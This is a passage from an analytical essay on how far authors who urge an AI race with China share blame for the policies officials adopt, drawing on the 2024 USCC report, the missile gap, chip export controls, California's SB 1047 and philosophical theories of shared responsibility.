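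*Noerr* gives an author who advocates an AI race the broadest legal protection but the least moral reassurance. Justice Black protected the railroads so that governments could keep hearing from people with something to gain, and he would have protected them just as firmly if they had written the governor's veto themselves. Like Scanlon's principle about speech, that protection doesn't settle whether an author deserves blame.

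## Were the officials' decisions free and informed?

Even under the autonomy doctrine, an official's decision relieves an author of responsibility only if the official was free to decide otherwise and knew what she was deciding. Legislators are nearly always free to decide otherwise, but they less often know what they are deciding. How much that matters to the author's responsibility depends on why they were badly informed.

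### Pressure and duress

A senator who wants to vote against a crash programme to build AGI may have a lot to lose. Party leaders can keep her off the committee she wants. An opponent can run advertisements calling her soft on China, and a technology company can give its money to him. If she gives in, she may say afterwards that she had no choice.

Political pressure on an official is not duress in English criminal law, which requires a threat of death or serious injury. Losing an election is less serious, and the voters, party leaders and donors who threaten to withdraw their support do her no wrong, because they are entitled to withdraw it. She also sought the office knowing that people would press her like this. She can still vote no, though she may lose her seat, a risk that anyone who takes public office accepts.

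If someone threatened a senator's family, her vote would not be free. Responsibility would then pass to whoever made the threat, not to an essayist who favoured the same policy. The test in Williams's version of the doctrine is whether the earlier person's own conduct caused the stress, and most essayists put no one under stress. An author who also pays for hostile advertisements against her is still not guilty of duress, but he can't claim that he only gave her reasons.

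Some of the pressure comes from the argument itself. If China will build AGI and dominate the world unless America gets there first, officials may seem to have only one option. The law has a similar plea, sometimes called duress of circumstances, for people who act because of a dangerous situation rather than someone's demand. In *R v Hasan* (2005), Lord Bingham insisted that a person who pleads duress must have had reasonable grounds for believing in the threat, not just a sincere belief. By that standard, a senator who says that China left her no choice has to show that she had good reason to think so, which is a question about her information rather than her freedom.

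Even a senator with good reason to fear China has choices. She could fund the programme on condition that laboratories pass safety tests, tighten the chip controls instead, or ask the president to try talks first. If racing is the only way to prevent something much worse, she is right to vote for it, and perhaps no one is to blame.

Legislators sometimes talk about their own choices as if they were predicting events outside their control. At one of the hearings on AI that he chaired in 2023 and 2024, Senator Richard Blumenthal mentioned that some experts wanted to pause AI development and said he didn't think it was going to happen. He may have been right about a worldwide pause, which Congress could not impose, but senators like him had some influence over whether American companies paused.

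### What the official knew about the evidence

An essayist might write that China has three times as many advanced AI chips as it really has, and a senator might repeat the figure when she votes for the crash programme. This could happen in four ways.

Her staff may have told her that the figure was a guess, and she may have used it because it sounded alarming. In that case the essay did not mislead her, so under the autonomy doctrine her decision relieves the author of responsibility for what follows. If she had already made up her mind, the figure was not even a factual cause of her vote. But some of her colleagues may have believed the figure when they heard it from her, and the author is still responsible for misinforming them. He is also still at fault if he published it without checking it.

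An official might also have been able to check the figure but failed to. She didn't know the truth, so her decision was not informed, and the doctrine, taken literally, keeps the author responsible because the official was careless. That result is odd, but the courts have accepted something similar. In *Redgrave v Hurd* (1881), a man agreed to buy a solicitor's house and a share in his practice after hearing that the practice earned about £300 a year. The seller had offered him papers that would have shown it earned much less, but he had not studied them. The Court of Appeal still let him out of the contract, because the seller could not defend a false statement by saying that the buyer might have discovered the truth. An author who supplies figures to busy officials also expects them to rely on those figures.

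The senator has no excuse either, since it was her job to ask. She and the author can both be to blame, provided that blaming one does not reduce the blame on the other. If she avoided checking because she suspected what she would find, she is much more at fault, even though she is no better informed. Criminal courts often treat such wilful blindness as knowledge, which would put her in the same position as the senator whose staff had warned her.

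The official may instead have reasonably relied on an expert. She can't check everything herself, so she does nothing wrong by trusting someone who knows the subject, has no obvious stake in the answer and is not contradicted by other experts she has heard. If the expert was careless, the mistake is mainly his fault, although *SAAMCO* suggests that he is responsible only for the dangers he undertook to advise on. If he was careful and still wrong, perhaps nobody is to blame.

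Finally, the author may have deliberately misled the senator, either by inventing the figure or by using true statements deceptively. For example, he could accurately quote China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 as proof that China is racing to build AGI, but leave out that one of the plan's main targets was an AI industry worth a trillion yuan. Like Omar in Blomberg's Deception case, the senator would be deciding on information that someone had arranged to mislead her. Her decision then does not reduce the author's responsibility, unless she had enough sound evidence to make the same choice without him.

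A false figure leaves the senator equally uninformed whether the author lied or made an honest mistake. Lord Bingham listed deception and mistake together among the exceptions in *Kennedy*, and neither author can say that the senator knew what she was choosing. But the two authors don't deserve the same blame. The liar wants her to act on something he knows to be false, so he is using her judgement for his own ends. The mistaken author tells her what he believes, and his blame depends on how careful he was, so he may deserve none. If a reader points out the error and he lets officials go on quoting the figure, however, he is misleading them from then on.

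### The evidence in the 2024 report to Congress

Congress has not funded the AGI programme that the USCC proposed in 2024, but we can still ask whether a member who voted for it because of the commission's report would have made an informed choice.

The journalist Garrison Lovely thought the report gave Congress very little information to base a decision on. On the day it came out, he wrote that its 793 pages mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always where the commissioners were recommending that America race to build it. One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, had told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Lovely found no evidence for this in the report, and Helberg did not reply to his request for comment. Lovely argued that the commissioners would surely have printed solid evidence if they had it, though he did not claim that China wasn't racing.

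The text largely supports him. USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the report's chapter on AI, puts the AGI recommendation near the beginning and doesn't mention AGI again in its long discussion of AI. The commissioners describe China's chips, cloud computing, data, AI models and military contracts in detail. None of this is evidence of a Chinese project to build AGI, and much of it suggests that China was behind. They report that most experts thought the United States led in generative AI. They cite the chairman of the Chinese company Alibaba, who said Chinese firms were at least two years behind, and suggest that censorship may hold Chinese models back.

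Lovely also listed technical errors, which suggested to him that nobody who knew much about AI had read a draft. Most of these errors do appear in the commission's report. The commissioners called OpenAI "a closed model", although it is a company. They wrote that generative models can "transmit algorithms into text", which makes no technical sense. In a single sentence, they defined AGI both as systems at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain and as systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Those are different targets, and anyone running a programme to acquire AGI would need to know which one to aim for. USCC's *Two Loops* (March 2026), a paper on China's open AI models, still used the commission's 2024 definition.

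Lovely also made minor errors. He complained that the report refers several times to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, but the name appears only once in the chapter's discussion of AI. He said the whole report has 344 endnotes, but this chapter alone has more than 600.

One reader replied that much of Lovely's criticism missed the point, although he too doubted that China had been racing. He argued that a plan from 2017 is a poor guide to what China's leaders privately intend now, and that public statements can't settle what they intend. He added that someone can get product names wrong and still see that AGI would matter enormously. Lovely answered that if a commission like this one couldn't find evidence of a Chinese race to AGI, that was fairly convincing evidence against there being one.

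How convincing the chapter's lack of evidence is depends on how hard the commissioners looked. Nothing in the chapter suggests that they investigated whether China had an AGI programme, so we can learn little about China from the missing evidence. We can learn more about the recommendation, which the commissioners put first on their list without making a case for it. The reader was right that public documents can't reveal a secret intention. But Helberg faces the same difficulty. If public evidence can't show that China isn't racing, we need to know what evidence he had that it was.

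Some of the commissioners had heard how little outsiders knew about China's military uses of AI. At their February 2024 hearing on technology, Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security told them that these uses were "still shrouded in secrecy" and that public information about specific systems was sparse (USCC, *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition*, 2024). Helberg, who co-chaired the hearing, asked whether the Chinese military was training AI models to target Americans with propaganda. Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, said he could not point to any public research on this but would not be surprised if it was. Stokes thought it would be prudent to assume so. The other co-chair, Michael Wessel, said, "if we can think of it, they have thought of it."

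Assuming the worst is a poor basis for telling Congress what China is doing, though it can be sensible when planning a defence. Stokes wanted America to keep its military AI at the cutting edge and test it rigorously, restrict Chinese military AI fairly narrowly, talk to China about the risks, and gather better intelligence. He did not propose a crash programme to build AGI. Helberg had opened the hearing by saying that parity with China would mean the West was losing and that dominance should be America's guiding aim. The eventual recommendation is closer to Helberg's opening statement than to Stokes's testimony. The transcript lists seven commissioners, so five of the 12 who later approved the report may not have heard the witnesses.

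The commissioners may have known more than they published. In the letter accompanying the report, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission told Congress that it had received classified briefings and could put what it learned in a classified annex. The letter gives examples of the topics, including Taiwan's priorities and China's overhead surveillance. AGI is not among the examples, but the list is incomplete. Classified evidence might have made the commissioners' vote better informed. It would not have helped a member of Congress who read only the public version, though she could have asked whether it existed.

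A member who voted for the programme because of the public report would therefore have been careless rather than deceived. An aide who searched the text for "AGI" could have found the gap in minutes. The commissioners did not state in the chapter that China was racing to build AGI, so they did not mislead her there. Helberg's remark to Reuters is more troubling, because a member might reasonably have assumed that a commissioner who made such a definite claim had seen secret intelligence. If he had seen none, he would share the blame for her mistake, even if he believed what he said.

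A supporter could reply that the recommendation never depended on a Chinese AGI project, because America would be safer building AGI first whatever China was doing. In that case, members most needed to know how dangerous it would be to hurry. The commissioners did warn that AI in military decision-making could make a crisis escalate faster. But they attached no safety conditions to the AGI programme and did not explain how anyone would control the systems it built.

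### What else Congress had heard

By the time the commissioners reported, senators had heard about AI from many other people. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed the six hearings held by Blumenthal's subcommittee, which included about 15 hours of testimony. She found that industry witnesses often put forward three ideas that senators took up: that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop it, and that American companies were building it in line with American values, in contrast to China.

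Leach shows that senators sometimes dropped the witnesses' qualifications. At the first hearing, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AI might one day help to cure cancer and address climate change, but that current systems could not do so. At the next hearing, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that caveat. An author should not be held responsible when an official omits a caveat the author included.

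It is less clear that the senators got these ideas from the witnesses. Leach quotes William Dally, chief scientist at the chipmaker Nvidia, saying that the AI genie was already out of the bottle, and quotes Senator Cory Booker using the same image. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third. Senator Chris Coons also raised the contrast with China at the first hearing, before the two industry witnesses Leach quotes on competition with other countries had testified. So the senators didn't get these ideas from those witnesses at those hearings, though they may have picked them up from industry elsewhere.

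Leach also writes that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. In one place she says that ten of 16 participants represented it, but her list has 21 witnesses. She classes eight of them only as members of the industry and three more as belonging partly to it.

The list also includes several prominent critics. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell testified at the second hearing. Both had signed a 2023 open letter calling on laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, testified at the last hearing. Altman himself acknowledged that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world".

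So the senators on this subcommittee could not later say that nobody had warned them about advanced AI. Other members of Congress might have a better excuse, since few of them would have followed the subcommittee's 15 hours of hearings. Leach's examples also give no evidence for or against the existence of a Chinese AGI project. Government agencies had given Congress some information on Chinese AI. For example, Stokes quoted the Pentagon's annual report on China's military about the pursuit of more autonomous drones. But he suggested that Congress require a new section on AI in that report, because the public still lacked an accurate picture of China's progress.

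A senator could therefore have known a great deal about the dangers of a crash programme and still been wrong about the reason for having one. By the test in *Field*, her decision might count as informed, since she understood the act and its dangers. But those dangers may be worth accepting only if a rival is close behind, so a senator with false beliefs about China could understand them all and still not know whether to accept them.

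### The missile gap

Lovely compared the AGI recommendation to the "missile gap", the belief in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States in long-range nuclear missiles. The comparison is useful because we now know roughly what the Soviets had, and a good deal about what two presidents knew at the time.

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry nuclear warheads between continents. A month later, a committee of private citizens gave President Dwight Eisenhower a secret report on how to survive a nuclear attack. It became known as the Gaither report, after the committee's first chairman. Eisenhower had asked mainly about civil defence, but the committee also warned that by 1959 Soviet missiles might be able to destroy America's bombers on the ground, and it proposed about $44 billion in extra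 spending over five years. Newspapers reported its conclusions within weeks.

Just after Sputnik, eminent advisers told Eisenhower that the Soviet Union would soon be ahead. He sped up some missile work but rejected most of the programme they asked for. American U-2 spy planes had photographed the Soviet Union since July 1956 without finding large numbers of missiles ready for use, but they had covered only part of the country, so he couldn't rule out a larger force. His refusal is good evidence that such a warning leaves a president free to say no. It is weaker evidence about senators, because Eisenhower was in his second term and could not run again.

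John F. Kennedy, then a senator, warned of the missile gap in a speech in August 1958. He was reasonably relying on experts. Official intelligence estimates projected that the Soviets could have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years, and Eisenhower would not reveal the U-2 flights that gave him doubts. Lovely treats the missile gap as an example of a claim made without evidence, which is too simple. The experts had evidence of Soviet missile tests, but they estimated how many missiles the Soviets could build, and many people mistook this for an estimate of how many they were building.

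Kennedy had less excuse by 1960. The estimates had come down, and the agencies disagreed, with the air force expecting several times as many Soviet missiles as the army and navy. Kennedy, the Democratic candidate for president, received intelligence briefings that summer and kept campaigning on the missile gap. Historians still argue about what he believed. His briefers do not seem to have told him plainly that there was no gap, but he could have pressed them, and he had an obvious political reason not to.

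The evidence against the gap then built up quickly. An American satellite returned its first photographs of the Soviet Union in August 1960. In January 1961, in his last State of the Union message, Eisenhower told Congress that the missile gap showed every sign of being a fiction. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's new defense secretary, told reporters in February that the Soviets were not ahead, and the White House played down his remarks. By September a new intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was probably about four, while the United States had dozens of missiles.

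Kennedy knew by the autumn of 1961 that the evidence for the original alarm had collapsed, but he kept expanding the American missile force. Anyone who blames the Gaither committee for the later build-up has to explain why it continued without the belief that the committee had helped to spread. Perhaps Kennedy had promised voters too much to turn back, or the armed services had already made plans that depended on the money. Either would give the committee some continuing influence, but Kennedy was still free to stop the build-up.

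So an author's responsibility may change over the life of a policy. If Congress funded an AGI programme for ten years, an essayist whose mistaken figures helped to win the first vote might share responsibility for that vote. He would be much less responsible for the last vote if officials had good evidence about China by then and continued the programme anyway.

Officials might never get such evidence. A satellite can photograph a missile on its launcher, but Stokes told the commissioners that much military AI is software, which is harder to observe this way. An intention to build AGI is even harder to observe. Authors who write about China's intentions have more reason than the Gaither committee had to tell officials how unsure they are, because officials are less likely to discover a mistake.

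## What if officials used the framing for policies its author did not want?

An official may understand an author's argument and still use it to support a policy the author opposes. Biden's officials wanted to keep a large lead over China, so they restricted its access to advanced chips. Trump's officials also talked about winning a race with China, but gave this as a reason to sell more American technology abroad and to regulate AI less at home. An author who wanted only one of these policies has some reason to ask why he should be held responsible for the others.

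### Two ideas of winning

The Biden and Trump administrations both believed in an AI race but disagreed about what winning it meant. According to Transformer, senior Biden officials came to think that AGI might arrive soon and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. If so, selling chips to China helps a rival build it. Some of Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was close, and Sriram Krishnan called the idea a distraction. David Sacks said America would win if the world ran on American technology rather than China's. On that view, selling chips to China keeps a customer from buying Chinese ones.

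Trump's chip policy then changed direction several times. In April 2025 the administration halted exports of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to meet American export limits, and three months later it reversed itself, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider qualifying licence applications for the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip, case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them. ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports that by 11 May the department had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell.

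Few of those chips seem to have arrived. In July a Commerce official told Congress that only a very small quantity had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). By November Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China.

Chinese companies could also rent computing power in other countries. In January 2025, Biden's officials issued a rule limiting the sale of AI chips around the world. The Commerce Department soon said it would not enforce the rule, but did not rescind it until 16 November 2026. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that in the meantime, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used.

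The rule that replaced it requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia or Brazil, with an exception for American companies' data centres there. Foreign data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies must get licences within 90 days to continue, or they may face export restrictions themselves. Some senators want to go further. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) mentions bills that would let Congress review chip licences and would compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions. But four days after the rule came out, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sales of older Nvidia chips to China needed no further limits.

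Events largely unrelated to anyone's essay may explain the timing of the rule. Days before it, Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. Kate Koren, a former Commerce official, said that Nvidia and Huang had been key drivers of the argument for selling chips to China, and that the revelations had put it in question. Trump said the dispute inside his administration was between people who wanted to be friendly with China and people who wanted a "blowup", and that both views were acceptable.

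### The race argument against state laws

Opponents of regulation have used the race with China too. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that Chinese companies were rapidly catching up and that this was the worst time for new burdens. The firm also paid for a website warning that the bill would let China take the lead, and Fortune (2024) reported that other opponents gave the same warning.

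OpenAI (2024) made a narrower argument. It supported the bill's safety goals but said the federal government should set the rules, partly because this would help America keep its advantage over "countries like China".

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He had probably seen the China argument, because OpenAI had copied him into its letter, but Newsom (2024) did not mention China in his veto message. He objected that the bill covered large models even when they were not used for anything risky, and that smaller models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also worried about holding back innovation, which is close to what the race advocates had said. But he disagreed with the view that California had no role in regulating AI's implications for national security, which had been OpenAI's main point. If SB 1047 would have prevented some later disaster, the veto message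 would not support blaming a race author for it. A year later Newsom signed a different law, which requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

The link is clearer in Washington. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Supporters warned that America would otherwise lose the AI arms race to China, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* notes. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* reports that the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1.

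Trump then acted without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, he declared that America was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that its AI companies needed freedom from cumbersome regulation to win. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the commerce secretary to make states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband money. But he did not name China, and several of his reasons had nothing to do with a race, including his complaints that start-ups would struggle to comply with 50 sets of rules and that some states were forcing ideological bias into AI models.

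An executive order cannot cancel a state law, and by late October 2026 Congress had not passed a law that would. Trump had proposed a national framework in March, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). In June a Republican and a Democrat in the House released a draft bill that would override some state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft would, however, also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, as Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* explains.

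### What the authors asked for

Few race advocates asked for all of these policies. In 2021 the NSCAI wanted more government spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Leopold Aschenbrenner called for a trillion-dollar building programme in *Situational Awareness*. He also wanted laboratories to guard their secrets far better against Chinese spies and to work much harder on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what their makers intend.

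In "Machines of Loving Grace", published in October 2024, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei proposed an "entente" of allied countries that would build powerful AI quickly and keep key chips from their rivals. Under his proposal, authoritarian countries could either become liberal democracies and share in AI's economic benefits, or face an alliance with stronger armed forces.

The table sets these proposals beside what officials did. A match does not show that officials got the idea from the author.

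| Proposal | What officials did |
|---|---|
| NSCAI: raise Pentagon spending on AI fivefold | Taken in part. The Pentagon's request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024 |
| NSCAI: tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, together with allies | Taken, and extended to chips in 2022. Some senators still want to make allies match the American rules |
| Aschenbrenner: build computing and power capacity on a trillion-dollar scale | Taken in part. The AI Action Plan promised to speed up construction |
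| Aschenbrenner: secure the laboratories and work on alignment | Mostly dropped as a condition of racing, though companies made voluntary commitments in September 2026 |
| Amodei: keep key chips from China | Already policy when he wrote. Trump's officials partly reversed it in 2025 and 2026, then tightened it again in November 2026 |
| Amodei: form an alliance that rewards countries for becoming democracies | Dropped. Trump's officials preferred to sell American technology as widely as possible |

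The proposals to spend and build did fairly well, perhaps because companies and government departments wanted them anyway. Those that would have slowed companies down did worse. When officials licensed H200s for China, they rejected Amodei's advice. Officials who speed up construction and ignore alignment are instead following half of Aschenbrenner's advice, which may be worse than following none of it. Similarly, a doctor may prescribe a strong painkiller with a second drug to protect the stomach. A patient who takes only the painkiller is not doing what the doctor recommended, but would not be taking it without the prescription.

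### Intention, foresight and the expected route

Suppose an author who wants export controls writes that America must beat China, and a governor quotes him when she vetoes a safety law. The author's responsibility depends partly on his state of mind. He intends the controls, since they are his reason for writing. He foresees the veto if he expects someone to use his essay this way, even if he hopes nobody will. If the thought never occurred to him, the veto may still have been foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable person with his knowledge would have expected something like it.

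We can often tell whether an advocate intended a result or merely foresaw it by asking whether he would have failed without it. If the governor had signed the safety law, an author who wanted only export controls would have lost nothing. But a lobbyist who talked about China to stop the law would have failed, so he intended the veto regardless of what he said about chips.

These differences affect how the author must defend himself. If he intended the veto, he has to defend the veto. If he only foresaw it, he can say the controls were worth the risk, though he has to show he took the risk seriously. If he should have foreseen it and didn't, he was negligent, which is usually the least serious of these faults. If nobody could have been expected to foresee it, he is not to blame.

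The harm must also come about in roughly the way the author expected, at least under Blomberg's principle about how blame passes from an action to its result. A man who sends his rival a poisoned cake has not murdered him if a lorry hits the rival on the way to collect it, because the poison played no part in the death, even though the man wanted the death and caused it.

It is harder to say what counts as "roughly" when the intermediate step is a policy. The author expected officials to quote him and restrict chips, but they quoted him and vetoed a safety law. That matches his expectation if we describe it broadly, as officials quoting him and changing policy, but not if we describe it narrowly, as officials restricting chips. This means we could choose whichever description gave the verdict we wanted.

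A better way is to ask what made the essay risky to publish. One danger of telling officials that they must win no matter what is that they may believe it and sacrifice safety. If a governor then vetoes a safety law in order to win, the author can't call the harm a freak result, because a careful person would have worried about it. A detailed paper on chip licences carries different risks, such as smuggling, retaliation and lost sales, and a veto of a safety law in California would be a strange result of it.

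A policy can also cause harm in unexpected ways when officials do exactly what an author asked. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* tracked how often developers copied openly available language-model software on GitHub. Around major American policy events, including new chip controls, copying of projects linked to China rose by 0.143 copies per project per week, compared with 0.012 for projects linked to the United States. Research in China also shifted towards methods that need less computing power.

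Suppose the controls did help to cause this. An author who proposed them could have predicted that China would try to make its own chips, but would have had more trouble predicting that Chinese companies would give away good models and that American companies would adopt them. If those models did harm, he could say in his defense that he had not expected it, but not that officials had misused his work.

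### Whose decision is a selective use?

The simplest defence of the author is that he didn't call for these policies. Aschenbrenner wanted a lead over China partly to leave time for safety, so he was arguing for something else. "We are in a race with China" does not imply that a state should drop its safety rules. To conclude that, an official must also assume that the benefits of the rules don't justify how much they slow America down. Officials who make that assumption themselves, or take it from a lobbyist, have made a new decision and should answer for it.

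The two chip policies support this defence. Officials cited the same race as a reason both to withhold chips and to sell them, so belief in a race cannot explain why they chose one policy over the other. The defence is strongest when officials did the opposite of what an author advised. If an H200 that Trump's officials licensed for a Chinese company contributed to some harm, it would be odd to blame Amodei, who had argued for keeping such chips away from China. His position would be closer to that of Martin Luther King Jr., who was not responsible for what people did in opposition to him.

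A critic can reply that an argument can do damage without selecting a policy. Talk of a race can make policies officials have already chosen seem urgent, and make anyone who objects seem disloyal. Samm Sacks of New America told Transformer that there was an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". If so, authors who know Washington well know this too, and should expect officials to remember a short, frightening message better than the policy that came with it.

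How clearly authors could have foreseen this use of their framing depends on when they wrote. Mark Zuckerberg had used Chinese competition as an argument against regulation in 2018, so the NSCAI's commissioners had some warning by 2021. Amodei had much more by October 2024, because opponents of SB 1047 had spent the summer arguing that a safety law would help China, and his own company had written to Newsom about the bill.

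The critic is right that selective use has been foreseeable since at least 2024. But an author may foresee a misuse of his work and still be right to publish it. A virologist who warns of an epidemic can expect some politician to use her warning as an excuse to close a border he already wanted closed. If her warning is sound and she has not exaggerated it, the politician is to blame for the excuse. If she were to blame, nobody could rightly warn of a danger that someone else might exploit.

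We can fairly ask the virologist and the race author to take easy precautions. An author who exaggerates is much harder to defend, because the exaggeration is what makes his warning so useful to other people. If he writes that a single lost month could mean the end of freedom, he has given officials a reason to skip anything that takes a month, including a safety test.

### Caveats, detailed proposals and corrections

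The easiest precaution is a caveat, which works better when it is part of the request. If an author asks Congress to pay only laboratories that pass safety tests, an official who wants to drop the condition has to cut his sentence in half. If he asks for the money on page 1 and discusses safety on page 90, she can quote him accurately without mentioning safety. She is responsible for that omission, but an author who knows that busy people read only the summary should put the condition there.

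A caveat also shows that the author foresaw how the framing might be misused. Someone who writes that the race is no excuse for carelessness can't claim later that he never imagined anyone using it as one. We expect more of him than of an author who gave the matter no thought, but he has done some of what we expect by adding the caveat, so his foresight alone doesn't make him more to blame.

Detailed proposals can increase or reduce an author's responsibility, depending on whether officials follow them. If he lists the chips that should need a licence and officials adopt the list, he is closely tied to the result. If they do something else, anyone can check the rule against his list and see that it was not his idea. An author who offers only a slogan cannot show this difference, because he never said what he wanted. Alexandr Wang, who ran the newspaper advertisement about winning "the AI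 War", had a five-point plan, but readers had to scan a code to see it, so a senator who looked only at the page would have seen just the slogan.

An author can also object after officials have used his work. That won't undo the vote, but anyone who votes later will know that he does not support what the officials are doing. To count for much, an objection should come soon after he learns of the misuse and should reach the people who relied on him. A footnote in his next book would not be enough. He may lose invitations to the White House by objecting, which is a reason to believe him. Silence looks worse if he profits from the part of his proposal that officials kept.

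No clear example has emerged of an author who advocated an AI race publicly objecting to an official's use of their essay. The closest case is a letter about SB 1047 that Anthropic sent to Governor Newsom on 21 August 2024, the same day OpenAI wrote to oppose the bill. Anthropic had asked for amendments and received many of them, and it now wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain (Anthropic, 2024).

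The letter came before Amodei published "Machines of Loving Grace", so it was not a correction, and it did not defend the bill strongly. But it does show that a company whose chief executive wanted to stay ahead of China did not think that doing so required California to reject a safety law. If someone later quoted his essay to argue that it did, Amodei could point to the letter, and he would deserve less blame for that use of the essay than an author who had never taken a public position on safety laws. The letter would not reduce his blame for any harm from the chip controls, because he had asked for them.

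## How much of the blame reaches the author?

Critics often say that an author shares the blame for a policy without saying how large his share is. Philosophers and lawyers have given four main answers for cases in which someone else's free decision comes between a person's act and a harm. The person who acted first may deserve no blame for the harm, because the later decision ends his responsibility. He may be fully to blame, together with whoever made that decision. He may deserve a share of the blame in proportion to what he contributed. Or he may be to blame for the risk he took, whether or not any harm follows.

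### A report, a law and an accident

Suppose an author at a think tank publishes a report calling for a crash programme to build AGI. The report raises the chance that Congress enacts the programme from 0.20 to 0.30, and enactment raises the chance of a fatal accident from 0.02 to 0.05. The report therefore adds 0.10 × 0.03 = 0.003, or three in a thousand, to the chance of a fatal accident.

Suppose that Congress enacts the programme and the accident happens. The report raised the chance of enactment from 0.20 to 0.30, so there is a 1/3 chance that the programme was enacted because of the report. The programme raised the chance of an accident from 0.02 to 0.05, so there is a 3/5 chance that the accident happened because of the programme. The report made the difference only if both are true, and the chance of that is 1/3 × 3/5 = 1/5.

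This calculation assumes that the two links are independent and that neither step prevents the next. A real programme might prevent some accidents, perhaps by hiring more careful engineers. If it had a 0.04 chance of causing an accident and a 0.01 chance of preventing one, the overall chance of an accident would still rise from 0.02 to 0.05. But the law would have caused 4/5 of the accidents that followed it, and the chance that such an accident happened because of the report would be 4/15, so 1/5 is a minimum if prevention is possible.

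If several authors said the same thing, they may have jointly caused the rise from 0.20 to 0.30, and removing any one report might have changed very little.

### No blame after a free choice

Under the autonomy doctrine, these figures don't matter. If the members of Congress voted freely and knew what they were doing, the author is not to blame for the accident, and he would not be even if his report had raised the chance of enactment from 0.20 to 0.99.

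The doctrine has a practical advantage because an author can rely on it without knowing such probabilities, which nobody knows for a real report. But it is hard to say why a free choice should have such a drastic effect. In *Accountability and Intervening Agency*, Bazargan-Forward (2016) describes a common intuition that another person's intervening agency reduces or even eliminates an earlier person's responsibility, like a resistor in an electrical circuit. He quotes Kadish admitting that the source of this view is "a bit mysterious". A resistor usually weakens a current without stopping it, which is closer to how people in the experiments judged responsibility.

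### Is there only so much blame to go round?

The doctrine may seem more plausible than it should because people often think of blame as a fixed amount. On this view, if the officials are wholly to blame for the accident, none is left for the author. Everyday talk of "sharing" or "shifting" blame encourages the idea.

In "Sharing Responsibility" (1985), Michael Zimmerman argued that several people can be responsible for the same outcome, and that none of them is less responsible merely because the others are too. He thought it was a mistake to treat responsibility as a fixed amount, which he compared to a pie that gives each person a smaller slice as more people join in.

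Suppose a gunman shoots a man through the heart. If a second gunman, unknown to the first, fires at the same moment, and either bullet would have been enough to kill, the first gunman has still done the same thing, with the same intention and the same result. Yet on the fixed-sum view, he is less to blame because someone else also fired. He could reduce his blame to almost nothing by recruiting enough other shooters.

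The case is less clear if the victim was unusually hardy and it took both bullets to kill him. Zimmerman held that each gunman would still be as responsible as a lone killer. Every fatal shooting depends on circumstances, such as a clear line of fire and a victim without a bulletproof vest, and he saw no reason why it should matter that one of these circumstances was another person's shot. The second bullet arguably differs from the missing vest, because it did part of the killing rather than merely failing to prevent it, but this difference doesn't rescue the fixed-sum view. If the second gun had gone off by accident, the first gunman would have contributed just as little, and nobody else could have taken the rest of the blame.

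John Gardner gave a further reason to reject the fixed-sum view, in a passage that Blomberg quotes. He wrote that each of us has to justify our own actions, but "my actions include my actions of contributing to your actions". Publishing a report and voting for a law are different acts by different people, who may have different justifications. A senator has just as much to justify even if the author has something to justify too.

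Other people's involvement can still affect an author's blame indirectly. Mellema (1988), in *Individuals, Groups, and Shared Moral Responsibility*, tried to separate the factors that change each group member's responsibility from those that people wrongly think change it. An author may have had good reason to expect congressional staff to check his figures, which makes it less careless to publish a doubtful one. This excuse depends on what he reasonably expected and would be just as strong if the staff were blameless, so it doesn't work by moving his blame to them.

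If blame is not a fixed amount to be divided, the author can be to blame for the accident without the officials being any less to blame. But Blomberg's verdict on Stringer, "full but not sole blame", would fit only an author who wanted the accident. An author who was merely reckless deserves less blame for that reason, not because Congress voted.

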